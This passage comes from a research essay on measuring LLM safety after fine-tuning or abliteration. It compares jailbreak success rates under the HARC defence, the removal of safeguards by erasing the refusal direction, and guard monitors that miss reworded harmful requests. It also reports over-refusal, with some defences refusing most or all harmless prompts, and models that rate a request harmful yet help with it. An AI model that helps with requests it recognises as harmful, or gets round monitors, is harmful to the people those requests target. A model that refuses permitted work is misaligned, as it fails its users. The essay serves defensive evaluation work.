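With a margin of 0.5, a request with a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. On a harmless request, the method penalises any cosine above zero. It applies the same rule to the reply. Two further terms train the model on written refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The two signals become linked because both are trained to rise on the same requests, not because the formula makes one depend on the other. After training, the two directions are more closely aligned in the layers involved.

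The next table shows the results in percentages. The first five rows are attack success rates.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Llama 3.1 8B: HARC | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Qwen2.5 7B: HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | 47.0 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 65.5 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 24.5 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Disguise as code (CodeAttack) | 35.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
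| Average of the four attacks | 43.0 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 13.3 |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 10.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused, CoCoNot | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Average general ability | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests cut average attack success to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, but the two models then refused 23.9% and 33.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Another method, RepBend, cut attack success to 1.9% in Qwen by making it refuse every harmless prompt in both sets. HARC's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may not come entirely from the coupling, because only HARC had the term that preserves harmless answers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, HARC reduced attack success to below 1% for three of the attacks and from 68.8% to 24.2% for CodeAttack.

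HARC would probably not work on Model B. According to the paper, the method strengthens a harm signal the model already has, and defences of this type "lose their anchor" when an attack erases that signal. HARC also recalculates its directions from the model during training. If the model no longer separated harmful from harmless requests, the difference between their averages would be mostly noise.

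CodeAttack, whose prompts carry little harm signal to begin with, shows what this might look like in practice. The paper's explanation is that such prompts are at right angles to both directions, so the training has little to act on. But the gradient of a cosine is largest at a right angle, so the formula implies a strong push on any such prompt in the training data. A simpler explanation is that few or none of the training requests were disguised as code. If so, labelled examples might be able to rebuild a missing signal, which would help with Model B, though nobody seems to have tried this. All of HARC's tests began with intact models, and someone with access to the weights could undo its effect with about 160 harmful examples.

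So the owner of Model A could reasonably start with a method like HARC, while the owner of Model B would first have to teach the model the distinction again. The two models' refusal rates don't help in choosing between these approaches because they are identical.

### What published scores leave out

The study that found the fall in Gemma's ratings leaves ratings out of its main score. Russinovich and colleagues rank attacks by

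overall score = attack success rate × (utility after the attack ÷ utility before)

The second factor, relative utility, prevents an attack that ruins the model from scoring well. For the Gemma model, average attack success was about 0.76 and relative utility about 0.99, so the overall score is about 0.75. That score would be the same whether the mean harmfulness rating had stayed the same or fallen to 0, which is reasonable for a measure of an attacker's success. Across the models tested, the main method averaged 81%, abliteration 69% and TwinBreak 58%, but a defender can't tell from these figures which attack leaves the most to repair.

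Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the rise in this product when someone removes the safeguards. For example, if a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests, the product is 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and lowers accuracy to 68%, the product becomes 0.646, and the gap is 0.61. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the gap grew with model size.

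The product of knowledge and compliance is only a proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues say. A model that knows half the answers and complies half the time scores 0.25, but it might give correct dangerous help in anywhere from none to half of the cases, depending on how often it complies when it knows the answer. The toolkit also grades the quality of answers to harmless prompts, but it doesn't measure whether the model can tell dangerous requests from others.

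Halloran's comparison (April 2026) is broader. It covers six models, each changed once by fine-tuning and once by an edit that erases the refusal direction, and measures refusal, help with attacks, hallucination and general helpfulness. Each method lowered refusal more than the other on three models, so refusal rates alone would not have shown that the methods differ in other ways. One Llama model trained to reason refused 21.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 26.2% after the edit. When asked to write jailbreaks against another Llama model, the fine-tuned version succeeded for 35.2% of the goals and the edited version for 70.4%. The fine-tuned version made factual errors in 91.3% of its summaries, compared with 22.7% for the edited version.

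Halloran then trained the edited models on harmless instructions, and their success at writing attacks fell by an average of 37.5%. Without a measure of recognition, it is hard to tell whether the models had begun to act on a judgement of harm again or had just become worse at the task.

Removing refusal can change answers to questions that no model would refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model across 21,600 predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own predictions. Stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale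 from 0 to 1.

This is a draft by a single author, with one pair of models per family. The shift towards optimism was a preregistered hypothesis. Another preregistered hypothesis, about very low confidence, did not hold up, and the analysis of doubtful words was put together after the data came in. If the main result holds, harmfulness ratings become harder to interpret. A rating, much like a confidence score, is a number that a model reports about its own judgement, and here the same kind of edit changed such numbers without changing how consistently the models predicted. Gemma reported less confidence but was no more likely to change its answer when asked again.

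### What developers report

Microsoft's advice to test safety alongside capability applies to any team that adapts a model, but it does not cover harm ratings. The recommendation to add them is an inference from the evidence above.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, usually cover both how a model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless-response rate of 98.76% on requests that break its usage rules and a refusal rate of 0.08% on harmless ones. In July 2026, Anthropic again reported high harmless-response rates and low over-refusal in single-turn tests, this time for Claude Opus 5. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests on cyber-related coding tasks much more reliably than its predecessor but also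 over-refused more. The newer model may refuse at a lower level of perceived harm, or it may mistake more legitimate security work for attacks. Having both models rate how harmful the same requests are would help to tell which.

No 2026 model or system card seems to score a chat model's own ability to classify requests as harmful, though these documents are long and such a test could appear under another name. The closest precedent is OpenAI's October 2025 *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which scores two guard models on classifying text under several written policies at once, with the general models gpt-oss and gpt-5-thinking as baselines. Maginative reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger guard model and 43.2% for GPT-5. A text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies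 would score 47%.

OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* also includes safety results for chat. OpenAI does not recommend using these models for chat, but it includes the results because anyone can download the models and use them that way. Likewise, people will use a released chat model as a judge or build a monitor on it whether or not the developer intended this, so its ability to recognise harm is worth testing too.

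Reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have included less information about safety. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta described risk evaluations for Llama without giving methods or results, that Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 had a brief safety section, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as they could tell, none of these developers had tested what their models would do with the safeguards removed.

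### Objections

A recognition score should never offset a poor refusal rate, because recognition without refusal does not protect the customer whose password is at stake. If Model A writes the bank email, she is in the same danger even if the model would have rated the request 8 out of 9. Recognition is useful for what it lets an operator do next, which depends on who runs the model. Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model to misuse it will not install a monitor, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that nobody else can impose one. They also describe a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own purposes, accidentally weakens the safeguards and then offers the model to customers. If recognition has survived, that company can add a monitor or repair the refusals.

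Developers could also train a model to rate requests correctly and help with them anyway. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested already behaved in much this way. If release reports routinely included ratings, developers would have a reason to train for the rating question, and a good score could then hide damage elsewhere. Reporting refusal and recognition separately limits this problem, because in an average of the two, a gain on the rating question could make up for lost refusals. With separate figures, readers can see the failure that the objection describes when a model has a high recognition score and a low refusal rate. Evaluators can also vary the wording of the question, have the model judge finished answers as well as requests, and fit an activation probe where they have the weights.

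The main model's recognition of harm matters less in a hosted service with a good separate guard model, which can block a request however the main model judges it. But in the Latent Guard comparison, Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasively reworded requests, though newer guards may do better. Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 also failed on different prompts. A service built on Qwen2 that blocked whatever either one flagged would have caught at least 75% of the persuasive requests and 91.4% of those in templates. It would also have blocked at least 50% of the harmless prompts in the test, because Llama Guard alone flagged that many.

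Guards are language models too, and companies fine-tune them. Granite Guardian collapsed after training on harmless data of the kind a company might use to adapt a guard to its own field. When Hossain and colleagues added a penalty that kept the guard's harm-related states near their original positions, it still refused 75% of the harmful prompts after the same training. A developer who relies on a guard therefore still has to measure harm recognition, but in the guard instead of the released model, and has to repeat the test after every update to the guard.

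### A compact report format

Reporting harm recognition takes little extra work. A developer who already runs a refusal test with harmful and harmless prompts only needs to put the same prompts inside a question that asks for a harm rating. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* collected both harm ratings and actual responses for 900 prompts per model, including paraphrases. Here is a completed report for the two invented models, with harm ratings from 0 to 9.

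| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 91% | 8% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 76% | 76% |
| Average utility | 76.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Average rating, harmful prompts | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average rating, harmless prompts | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| AUROC of the ratings | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms | 84% | 72% | 6% |
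| Prompts without a usable rating | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| AUROC of a refitted activation probe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The first four rows do not distinguish Model A from Model B. Model B's probe score shows that its internal states still hold information about harm, which its ratings do not show. Its owner could try a monitor like Latent Guard immediately but should not let the model judge anything. If the probe had failed too, neither the monitor nor the model's judgments would be safe to rely on, and a repair that relies on an existing harm signal would be a poor first choice.

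Notes under the table should give the details that should accompany any refusal rate and the wording of the rating question, and say how the judge treated responses that were neither refusals nor harmful help. Wang and colleagues keep repetitive and unclassifiable responses in the total and count them as neither, so a model cannot improve its refusal rate by producing nonsense. The notes should also identify the exact model files and chat template. Fafuła had to discard a full run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the prompt, which could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the edit.

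The main patterns, compared with the original model, read as follows.

| Refusal of harmful prompts | AUROC of the ratings | Utility | Likely meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Holds | The model recognises harm but no longer acts on it | Restore refusal from the existing signal; add a monitor after testing it on this model |
| Falls | Falls | Holds | The model recognises less harm, or reports it less accurately | Fit a probe to find out which; do not use the model as a judge |
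| Holds | Falls | Holds | Refusals may depend on surface features such as alarming words | Test reworded harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The change has damaged the model generally | Return to the earlier version |
| Holds | Holds, but average ratings move | Holds | The model uses the scale differently | Reset any cut-off that relies on the ratings |

The third pattern is easy to miss because it looks like a perfect result in a report that covers only refusal and utility. Qwen came close to this pattern after Orgad and colleagues pruned its weights for detecting harm. It stopped classifying harmful requests as harmful but still refused most of them.
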